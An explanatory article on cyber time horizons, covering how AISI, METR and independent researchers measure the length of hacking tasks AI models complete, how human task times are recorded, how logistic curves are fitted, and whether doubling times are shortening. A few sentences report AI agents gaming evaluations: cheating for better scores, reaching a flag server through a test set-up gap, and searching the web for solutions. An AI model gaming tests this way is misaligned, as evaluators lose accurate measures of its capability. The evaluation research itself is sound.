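# How long a hacking task can AI complete? Cyber time horizons, their doubling times, and whether the pace is accelerating

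## What a cyber time horizon measures

A cyber time horizon measures how capable an AI model is at hacking tasks. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models, and several independent researchers use this measure to track progress.

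A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models in these tests are large language models, which read and write text in *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word. Evaluators measure how much a model processes during a test by counting tokens, and they usually set a maximum for each attempt, called the *token budget*.

A language model only produces text, so to act on a computer it needs a *scaffold*, software that runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and lets it try again. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a case in which a better scaffold raised the same model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Every result therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

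Many of the test tasks are *capture-the-flag* (CTF) tasks, a type of security puzzle. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes them as requiring cyber expertise to find a hidden "flag". The flag is a short string of text, so a program can check the answer. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. Peters (2025), a software engineer who measured cyber horizons as a personal project, drew on three collections of CTF tasks. The easiest come from a teaching platform for school students and take between ten seconds and ten minutes. The hardest is a competition problem that took the first team to solve it 25 hours.

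A *cyber range* is a larger test, in which the model has to work through a simulated computer network in a long chain of steps. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has 32 steps in nine milestones, and a model may use up to 100 million tokens on one attempt. AISI computes its time horizons from shorter, self-contained tasks rather than ranges, because it had only two ranges when it published its estimates.

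### From software tasks to hacking tasks

The time horizon began as a measure of software work. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They credit Ngo with the proposal to describe AI capability by how long a task takes a person, and point to similar concepts in Carlsmith and Cotra. To measure capability this way, they assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled professionals on most of them, and ran AI models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks. One task, picking out which of four files is a script, takes a person three seconds. Another, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. For each model, they fitted a curve relating success to human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon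 of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over the period, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the horizon formally in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For all tasks of a given kind that take humans time *t* to complete, *p*(*t*) is the average probability that a given model solves one of them. Longer tasks are harder on average, so *p*(*t*) falls as *t* rises. The horizon at success rate *q* is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = *q*. A model therefore has a separate horizon for each success rate and kind of task. A trend comes from plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates, which are not used to calculate the horizons themselves.

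METR's collection already contained some cybersecurity tasks, but around mid-2025 researchers began to apply the method to hacking alone. An appendix to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measured task length by how long human teams took to solve tasks in public hacking competitions. In July 2025 Peters used five task sets that took humans from half a second to 25 hours, and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. AISI then published its own series, in which the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research brought in ten professional security experts and estimated a horizon of roughly three hours for two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

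Peters' six-minute horizon and AISI's one-hour horizon both describe the best models of mid-2025 at the same success rate. The figures differ tenfold, but the tests had so little in common that neither figure means much without its test conditions. Peters gave each model one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool uses on the harder tasks, and anchored his human times to the speed of elite competition teams. AISI used its own tasks, usually allowed ten attempts at each, and relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take.

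### Reading one result in full

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, sets out those conditions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. AISI estimates that the model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed in 80% of attempts at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble the ones in AISI's collection.

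A model's time horizon on the same test can change several-fold depending on the success rate required. On METR's software tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio held on AISI's tasks, which it may not, Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly 1 to 1.5 hours.

An 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks is an average over tasks that suit the model to different degrees, so the model doesn't have an 80% chance on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

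AISI used a token budget of 2.5 million, which it describes as low, and a simple scaffold. Both choices make the results understate what the model could do with more tokens and better tools, but keep them comparable across models.

The 16 minutes is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, which could be too high or too low.

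A time horizon measured on one kind of task may not hold for others. AISI's narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, and AISI notes that these cover only some of the skills relevant to real attacks. Outside cybersecurity, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

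### Run time, speed and the longest solved task

According to METR, the time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, and the hours the model spends do not count. Because the horizon is a length of time, readers easily mistake it for how long a model can keep working on its own. Press reports encourage this mistake. For example, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) described the measure as an estimate of "how long AI systems can complete cybersecurity tasks autonomously".

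A model's run time can differ greatly from its time horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI, solved Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI built to be harder than its earlier ones, in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed 73.1 million tokens, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If run time were the horizon, GPT-6 Astra would be rated nearly three times as capable because it took longer to complete the same task. Run time also varies between runs of the same model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably from a single fast run.

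The horizon does not measure a model's speed either. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, METR explains, largely because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go. METR does not publish exact times because they depend heavily on who runs the model and how. The horizon is calculated from whether each attempt succeeded and how long the task takes a human, so a version of a model that worked at half the speed but solved the same tasks would have the same horizon.

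Completing many short tasks also does not lengthen a model's horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task, in METR's sense, is one that nobody can easily split up. Its example is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new bugs that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

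A model can solve some tasks much longer than its time horizon. The model o3 has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, yet Kwa and colleagues saw it succeed at several tasks that take people more than four hours. Those successes slightly raise its average on long tasks, but they do not set the horizon. A model with a long horizon can also fail short tasks, since models struggle with some things that people do quickly. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's figures, departs from the definition by describing the horizon as resting on the longest task a model can complete.

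### Why evaluators prefer it to a percentage score

The more familiar measure is the share of tasks a model solves, which AISI also publishes. In late 2023, the models it tested solved fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by the time of its Trends Report the best ones solved 50% on average. That is a large improvement, but the percentages depend on which tasks the testers included, and they cannot go above 100%.

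Kwa and colleagues' main complaint about existing tests was that models reach the top of each one so quickly that no single test allows a meaningful comparison between, say, GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-2 scores zero on tasks hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks it can do are trivial for the newer model. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts old and new models on one scale, at two seconds for GPT-2 and around an hour or two for the strongest models of early 2025. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for very different kinds of task.

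The unit also makes the result easier to explain. Peters calls this "legibility": a policymaker who hears that models manage a six-minute hacking task half the time understands roughly what that means, and can ask what would change if the six minutes became an hour or a day. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number without a unit, is broader than a time horizon, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that it is harder to interpret.

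They also show that the unit can mislead. Reanalysing METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and measuring progress in doublings treats them as equal. Their data concern software, and a cyber suite might have its flat range somewhere else or not at all, but AISI's 16 minutes would fall inside the one they found.

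### The question in dispute

Evaluators report progress as a doubling time, which is how long it takes for the horizon of the best available models to double. If the doubling time stays at eight months, a horizon of 16 minutes grows to 32 minutes after eight months and to 64 after sixteen. The gain in minutes is larger each time, but the pace, as the term is used in this debate, is constant. Acceleration means that the doubling time becomes shorter and stays shorter. In a jump, one unusually strong model lifts the horizon above the trend, and growth then continues at the old rate. In the months just after such a model appears, nobody can tell from the horizon alone whether it marks a jump or an acceleration.

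AISI cut its estimate of the cyber horizon's doubling time from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then came out well above both trends. In May 2026 AISI left open whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It used firmer language by December, when, according to The Straits Times, it called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". But AISI was commenting on the Zero Energy result, a success on one simulated network that doesn't provide a doubling time. Whether the cyber horizon's doubling time is getting shorter is a separate question, and the answer depends first on how accurately we know the time people need for the tasks used to calculate the horizon.

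## Human task time: whose hours are counted

Evaluators assign a human time to a task in one of four ways. They time experts doing it, ask experts how long it would take, estimate the time themselves with help from an AI model, or look up how long competitors took when the task appeared in a contest. These methods count different people's hours, so they can give different times for the same task.

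### Timing experts or asking them

Timing an expert, which evaluators call taking a *baseline*, is the most direct method. AISI considers baselines more objective than other measures of difficulty, but it has only a few for its six longest tasks. This is presumably in part because of cost, since an expert could do 32 fifteen-minute tasks in the time one eight-hour task takes. AISI also notes that other experts could have been faster or slower than the ones it timed.

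An expert who gives up on a task has no completion time to record. If evaluators count only successful attempts, hard tasks will look shorter than they are, because the people who finish them are mostly those best suited to them.

Asking experts for estimates costs less and can cover every task. But an estimator who has read the solution may forget how long it would take to find, and a cautious one may allow for problems that never arise.

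Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the ten professionals behind Lyptus Research's three-hour horizon calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks. Lyptus's advertisement for paid participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered tasks matched to each person's skills. A well-matched specialist takes less time than whichever security engineer happens to be free, since someone who specialises in websites may be slow at analysing compiled programs.

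### Estimating with an AI model

Peters had no professionals to ask when he published his six-minute horizon in July 2025. Of the 552 tasks in his five collections, only the 40 from Cybench came with times from people who had solved them in competition. He wrote 200 short command-line tasks himself, did some by hand and estimated times for the rest. For the other 312, he used a few tasks with known or estimated times as reference points, asked the model Claude 4 Opus to estimate a batch of others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process.

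Estimates made this way inherit the bias of their reference points. Peters used Cybench tasks as the reference for his two collections of school and university puzzles, so his estimates for puzzles written for students reflect the speed of elite competitors. The estimates were also weakest for long tasks. Peters reports that he relied heavily on the AI model as tasks became longer and more complex. He had hoped to use the original competition logs instead, but most of the old websites had disappeared, and the researchers who compiled the collections did not reply.

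One figure allows a rough check of Peters' range of ten seconds to ten minutes for the school puzzles. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) reports that the researchers who assembled that collection needed 3.5 minutes per puzzle on average, which falls within the range. No similar check exists for the long university tasks.

### First-blood times

Competition records are useful because real people solved the tasks and had a reason to hurry. The first team to solve a task gets extra points or a prize, and players call that first solve *first blood*. Zhang and colleagues collected 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and listed the first-blood time for each. The times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, but the researchers had to reconstruct them differently for each competition.

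| Competition | Tasks used | Teams | How the researchers obtained the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 17 | 4,493 | From the start of the competition to the earliest solution among the eight teams that solved everything |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | From the release of the task to an automatic announcement of the first solution |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | From the start of the competition to an automatic announcement of the first solution |
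| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Inferred from the organisers' messages |

These times can be too short because they come from the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, and several people may have worked on a task together. Such players are far from typical experts. At a smaller competition in March 2025, the best human teams kept pace with AI agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reports that these teams told the organisers they had long experience as professional players and already knew the standard techniques.

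First-blood times can also be too long. For 26 of the 40 tasks, the clock started when the competition began, not when a team opened the task. A team that spent three hours on other problems and then solved one of these tasks in 20 minutes would be recorded as taking three hours and 20 minutes. The two HKCert times are partly guesswork. For one of them, the organisers announced the first solutions four hours and 52 minutes into the competition. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the task had been released with a second batch at the four-hour mark, partly because it was labelled easy, and recorded 52 minutes.

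The two errors probably affect different tasks. An easy task is likely to have a very short first-blood time because many teams attempt it as soon as it appears. The recorded time for a hard task may be longer because teams leave it until they have solved easier ones.

Even so, first-blood times rank tasks by difficulty quite well. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 without hints, at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the tasks with a first-blood time of up to 11 minutes, and none succeeded on anything longer. British and American government testers later solved a 75-minute task with a different scaffold and more steps per attempt, so the sharp limit at 11 minutes was partly due to the set-up. But calculating a time horizon requires accurate task times as well as a good ranking.

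### Six minutes or one hour

A second estimate from spring 2025, by Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, was about ten times as long as Peters'. Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box competition with 62 challenges. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. The best of the four AI agents, CAI, solved 20 challenges and finished 859th. Palisade's own three agents solved five, three and two, because about two thirds of the challenges required connecting to outside machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do.

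Palisade adopted Hack The Box's method for measuring human times. The clock starts when a participant downloads the files or starts the challenge's server and stops when the participant submits the flag. Hack The Box uses the median participant's time. With these times, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* puts the 50% horizon at about one hour.

Peters suspected that his own horizon estimate was shorter because of whose times he used. He had compared it with METR's horizon of about an hour for software tasks, which is based on the times of hired professionals. In the discussion under Peters' *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a reader objected that first-blood times reflect the speed of the fastest team, not of a typical expert. Peters agreed and added that the effect could be large.

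Palisade's competitors ranged from casual players to professionals, so Palisade tested how much the choice of human matters by recalculating the horizon several times, each time treating a different top share of the human teams as the experts. With the AI results unchanged, the horizon moved by less than about a factor of ten. It is also unclear whose times the headline figure of one hour is based on. Palisade attributes it to the median participant in the text but to the top 1% of human teams in the graph's caption. If the caption is right, the one-hour horizon already reflects very strong players, and skill explains less of the gap with Peters. It could still explain some, since the top 1% of registered teams is about 80 teams and first blood goes to only one.

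The difference in how human time was measured makes the gap between the two horizons harder to explain. Many Cybench times include hours that a team spent on other tasks, which should have made Peters' horizon longer than Palisade's.

The AI agents also differed. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, whereas Peters used a standard one and kept each attempt short. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved ten times as many challenges as Palisade's weakest agent. The choice of human probably explains part of the gap between six minutes and an hour, but the difference in agents could explain as much.

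Peters later replaced his weakest data. In November 2025 he announced that he and Jack Payne would pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-blood times where these existed. That plan grew into the Lyptus study. Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page about one of the grants that paid for his work, that the funding also led to the founding of Lyptus.

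### Novices and teams of five

Less skilled people may never finish some of these tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which novices and technically trained people, some with a background in security, tried CTF tasks. They had eight hours and could consult the best chatbots of August 2025, but still found the harder tasks very difficult. A horizon based on novices' hours would therefore be much longer than one based on experts' hours, even if the AI model solved the same tasks.

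At the opposite extreme, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures tasks by how long they take a top professional team of five people. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI might develop. It defines an AI's *hacking horizon* as the time T for which the AI can solve 50% of the hacking tasks that take such a team T to complete, at no greater cost than the team.

A hacking horizon of one hour thus represents five hours of labour by leading specialists. Dean uses this conversion to express AI capability as a number of people. He forecast a horizon of 400 hours for August 2027, which is 2,000 person-hours for a team of five. With eight-hour working days, that equals 250 top hackers working for one day.

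Dean estimated the horizon by dividing Cybench's first-blood times by five. An AI that solved every Cybench task, including the one that took 25 hours, would have a hacking horizon of five hours. He reasons that competition organisers choose tasks they know to be solvable, while a team facing a real target might have to try about five approaches before one worked. The factor of five is his assumption, and no experiment supports it. Dean's forecast of 50 minutes for December 2025 therefore can't be compared directly with AISI's or Lyptus' horizons, which use a single expert's time without this adjustment.

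### How timing errors affect the trend

Errors in human time matter less for the doubling time than for the horizon if they are the same for short and long tasks. Let *t* be the recorded time of a task and *T* the true time, the time the chosen kind of expert would need. If the horizon in recorded time starts at *h* and doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months it is *h* · 2^(*m*/*D*).

If every recorded time *t* is wrong by the same factor *c*, the true time is *T* = *c* · *t*. The true horizon after *m* months is then *c* · *h* · 2^(*m*/*D*), which is *c* times the recorded horizon but still doubles every *D* months. If all of Peters' times were ten times too short for an ordinary professional, his six-minute horizon would become an hour and his doubling time would stay the same.

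The error may also grow or shrink with the length of the task. A simple way to describe this is *T* = *c* · *t*^*b*. When *b* is greater than 1, the recorded times understate long tasks more than short ones, and when *b* is less than 1 the opposite is true. The horizon is itself a task length, so it converts by the same formula:

*c* · (*h* · 2^(*m*/*D*))^*b* = *c* · *h*^*b* · 2^(*bm*/*D*)

This doubles every *D*/*b* months, so the measured doubling time must be divided by *b*. The table applies each kind of error to a recorded horizon that doubles every six months.

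| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded horizon | 4 min | 8 min | 16 min | 6 months |
| True horizon if *T* = 3*t* | 12 min | 24 min | 48 min | 6 months |
| True horizon if *T* = *t*^1.5 | 8 min | 23 min | 64 min | 4 months |
| True horizon if *T* = *t*^0.5 | 2 min | 2.8 min | 4 min | 12 months |

There is some evidence that *b* is below 1 for first-blood times. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an undated and unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, lists a range of human times for each collection. For Cybench the range is 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, while first-blood times run from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The summary's shortest time is about 19 times the shortest first-blood time, and its longest is about a quarter of the longest first-blood time. One would expect this if elite teams rush through easy tasks and leave hard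 ones until later.

If the two ranges cover the same tasks, *b* is about 0.35, and a recorded doubling time of six months would really be about 17 months. Across all five of Peters' collections, the same calculation gives a *b* of roughly 0.7 and a doubling time of eight to nine months. Both estimates are rough, because they use only the shortest and longest task in each range and Lyptus may have dropped some tasks. But they suggest that the choice of whose hours to count can affect the doubling time as well as the horizon.

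A constant *b* divides early and late doubling times by the same number, so it can't make steady progress look like acceleration, but an error that begins at a certain task length can. Suppose that the true horizon doubles every six months and that recorded times are accurate up to one hour. Beyond that, evaluators overestimate by a growing factor, recording a two-hour task as 2.8 hours and a four-hour task as eight. Over a year, the true horizon grows from one hour to four, while the recorded horizon grows from one hour to eight. The doubling time therefore appears to fall from six months to four once the horizon passes one hour.

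AISI's suite is vulnerable to this kind of error because it has so few baselines for its longest tasks. But nothing indicates that its experts overestimated how long those tasks take people, and if they underestimated it, the recorded trend would hide some real acceleration.

### Tasks whose length misleads

A task can be much easier or harder for a model than its length suggests, even if that length was measured perfectly. Some failures on quick tasks come from habits that a person would correct at once. In one Cybench task, the flag was split into pieces hidden in the same file. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved it when the scaffold required it to write down what each result meant. Without those notes, it found one piece in each of three attempts and submitted that as the whole answer. Newer models may no longer make this mistake. Peters suggests a more general reason why hacking is hard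 for models, which is that one wrong step can ruin an attempt without any sign of what went wrong, whereas a programmer usually gets an error message and another chance.

Other tasks take people a long time, but a model can finish them quickly if it has seen the answer. Players often publish their solutions after a competition, and these may end up in models' training data. Zhang and colleagues recount that a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student competition but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. Peters is nearly certain that many of his tasks were in the models' training data. Models also searched the web for solutions until he restricted their access.

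Faults in a test can make the time horizon look too long or too short. In an early version of Cybench, an agent got into the server holding the flag through a gap in the test set-up, without solving the task, so its success had nothing to do with how long a person would need. Zhang and colleagues closed the gap. Peters found tasks in existing collections that were broken and impossible to solve. Such a task still has an estimated human time, and every model's failure on it lowers the horizon. Zhang and colleagues guarded against broken tasks by writing a solution program for each task and checking automatically that it still produced the flag.

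## From success rates to a horizon: the fitted curve

Once every task has a human completion time, evaluators run the model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds. METR runs it six times per task. Its reviewers then look for attempts in which the model cheated to get a better score, and check whether it had enough tokens.

Every attempt must count as a success or a failure. This is easy with CTF tasks, because the model either submits the right flag or doesn't. Some of METR's software tasks give a score instead, so Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark for each at human-level performance. When they let partial scores count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They consider the longer figure too generous, since averaging half marks is easier than matching a human half the time.

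### Fitting the curve

To turn these results into a horizon, evaluators fit a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *H*₅₀ − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is a task's human time, *p*(*t*) is the predicted success rate, *H*₅₀ is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *H*₅₀, the logarithms cancel and *p*(*t*) is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Each doubling of *t*, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two, lowers the *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by *β*.

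A program searches for the values of *H*₅₀ and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Many tasks are variants of one another, so Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, close to the three hours that The Decoder reports from the Lyptus study, and assume that *β* is 0.6. The curve predicts these success rates:

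| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 24 minutes | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 65% |
| 3.2 hours | 50% |
| 6.4 hours | 35% |
| 12.8 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon lies between the second and third rows. To find it exactly, set *p*(*t*) to 0.8. The model then succeeds four times for every failure, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386:

*β*(log₂ *H*₅₀ − log₂ *H*₈₀) = 1.386

*H*₈₀ = *H*₅₀ · 2^(−1.386/*β*)

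With *β* = 0.6, the exponent is −2.31, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or about 39 minutes for a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours. This value of *β* is realistic for software tasks, for which Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. That gap corresponds to a *β* of about 0.5 to 0.7. METR writes the same formula with natural logarithms, so its *β* for this curve would be 0.87.

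### A method borrowed from exams

The formula comes from *item response theory*, which exam designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. The number of correct answers alone is a poor guide, because one student may have had easier questions. The theory therefore gives each student an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

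1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A program estimates all these numbers together from the table of right and wrong answers.

The prediction depends only on the difference between *θ* and *b*, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing, and the scale has no natural unit. Kwa and colleagues gave it one by setting a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. A model's ability is then the logarithm of its 50% horizon, so it can be converted into minutes or hours.

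They also changed the exam formula to have a steepness for each AI model instead of each question. This leaves fewer numbers to estimate, since they had many more tasks than models. It also makes each model's horizon depend only on its own results. In an ordinary exam analysis, adding a new student can change the estimated difficulty of the questions, and therefore the other students' estimated abilities.

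The horizon method requires a strong assumption, that longer tasks are harder for AI models. With the exam method, researchers could find that a ten-minute task is harder for the models than a one-hour task, but the horizon method treats the one-hour task as harder by definition. If the results don't follow that order, the curve fits badly.

### What the 50% and 80% thresholds are good for

Two models can have the same 50% horizon and very different 80% horizons. This table varies only the steepness of the curve in the earlier example:

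| *β* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success rate on 12.8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 hours | 17 minutes | 31% |
| 0.6 | 3.2 hours | 39 minutes | 23% |
| 1.0 | 3.2 hours | 73 minutes | 12% |

The model with the steepest curve is the most dependable on short tasks and the least likely to solve a very long one, which makes it the better choice for routine work. The model with the shallowest curve has the shortest 80% horizon, but it is the greater concern for anyone worried about an occasional success on a hard target.

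The 50% horizon is useful when failures do little harm, because a person can run the model again. But a model that has failed a task once will often fail it again, so repeated attempts help less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures. If attempts were independent and the fitted success rates were right, the figure should have been about 60%.

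The 80% horizon is closer to what people mean when they say a model can do something. As models improve, it also stays within the range of a test's task lengths for longer than the 50% horizon does. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. With *β* = 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 2.4 hours.

Horizons at higher thresholds would be even more useful for work in which mistakes have serious consequences, but evaluators can't measure them well. In the example, the 99% horizon would be just under one minute. METR explains that measuring such a horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

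People also fail some tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to the professionals who had timed the tasks and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although these professionals could spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is too low, because their payment scheme encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish. Still, a two-hour horizon doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a person given two hours.

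The choice of threshold matters less for the trend. If *β* is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was the same at both thresholds.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks

A different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different horizon. Evaluators can't easily build a second suite to measure the difference, so they estimate it with the *bootstrap*, which creates artificial suites from the one they have.

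AISI recalculated each model's horizon 1,000 times. Each time, a program drew tasks at random from the suite until it had as many as the suite contains. It could draw the same task more than once, so in a large suite any given task is left out about 37% of the time. The program then redrew the model's attempts at each chosen task in the same way and calculated a new horizon from the whole sample. AISI's chart shows the ranges that contain the middle 50% and the middle 95% of each model's 1,000 horizons.

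The method shows how little evidence there is about long tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so one draw may contain three of them and another nine, counting repeats. A strong model's horizon can change a lot depending on which are drawn. The upper limits for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are especially high because these models fail almost none of the long tasks, so there is little data on where the curve should fall.

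METR adds a level by drawing whole task families first, then tasks, then attempts. Its 95% intervals often run from half the estimated horizon to twice it. The trend is more certain than these intervals suggest, because all models face the same tasks. A draw with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, which has little effect on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time extended only about 19% above and below the estimate.

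However, redrawing tasks and attempts doesn't change the human times or the shape of the curve, so the intervals don't account for errors in either.

### How modelling choices change the horizon

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a post from March 2026, examines these errors for software tasks. METR had just corrected a mistake in its calculation, a penalty on high values of *β* (*regularisation*) that made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so its results mainly determine the upper part of its curve. A shallower curve falls more slowly from there and crosses 50% at a longer task. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

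Because of how the curve is fitted, failing easy tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon, and counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

This happens because a logistic curve predicts very few failures on short tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a curve with *β* = 0.6 predicts one failure in about 300 attempts at a one-minute task, while a curve with *β* = 1 predicts one in about 13,000. A single careless mistake is so unlikely under the steeper curve that the fitting process produces a shallower one, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

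METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including simple averages over tasks of similar length and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each method predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted them best.

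That result weakens conclusions based on the difference between two models' 80% horizons. Models may differ in steepness, as in the table above, but METR's data are too noisy to estimate the difference reliably. If all models share the same steepness, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by a constant, so both rank the models in the same order.

An earlier example shows how badly the curve can fit some task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model solved no tasks between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down. Only 14 samples lay between one and four hours, so either result could have been luck.

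A few tasks can affect a horizon as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks that involve optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and the model also does well at optimisation elsewhere.

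METR is least certain about the effect of errors in human time. It estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Even if errors are equally likely in both directions, the longest recorded times will tend to be too long, because some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. This lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for it might reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. AISI also relies on estimates for many of its tasks, so its longest ones may have the same problem even if its experts don't tend to overestimate.

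METR concludes that most of these choices leave the horizon within its published intervals, and that the selection of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty. A difference of 20% or 30% between two models' cyber horizons therefore means little, but the choice of curve could not explain a tenfold rise over several years.

### Does difficulty rise evenly with the logarithm of time?

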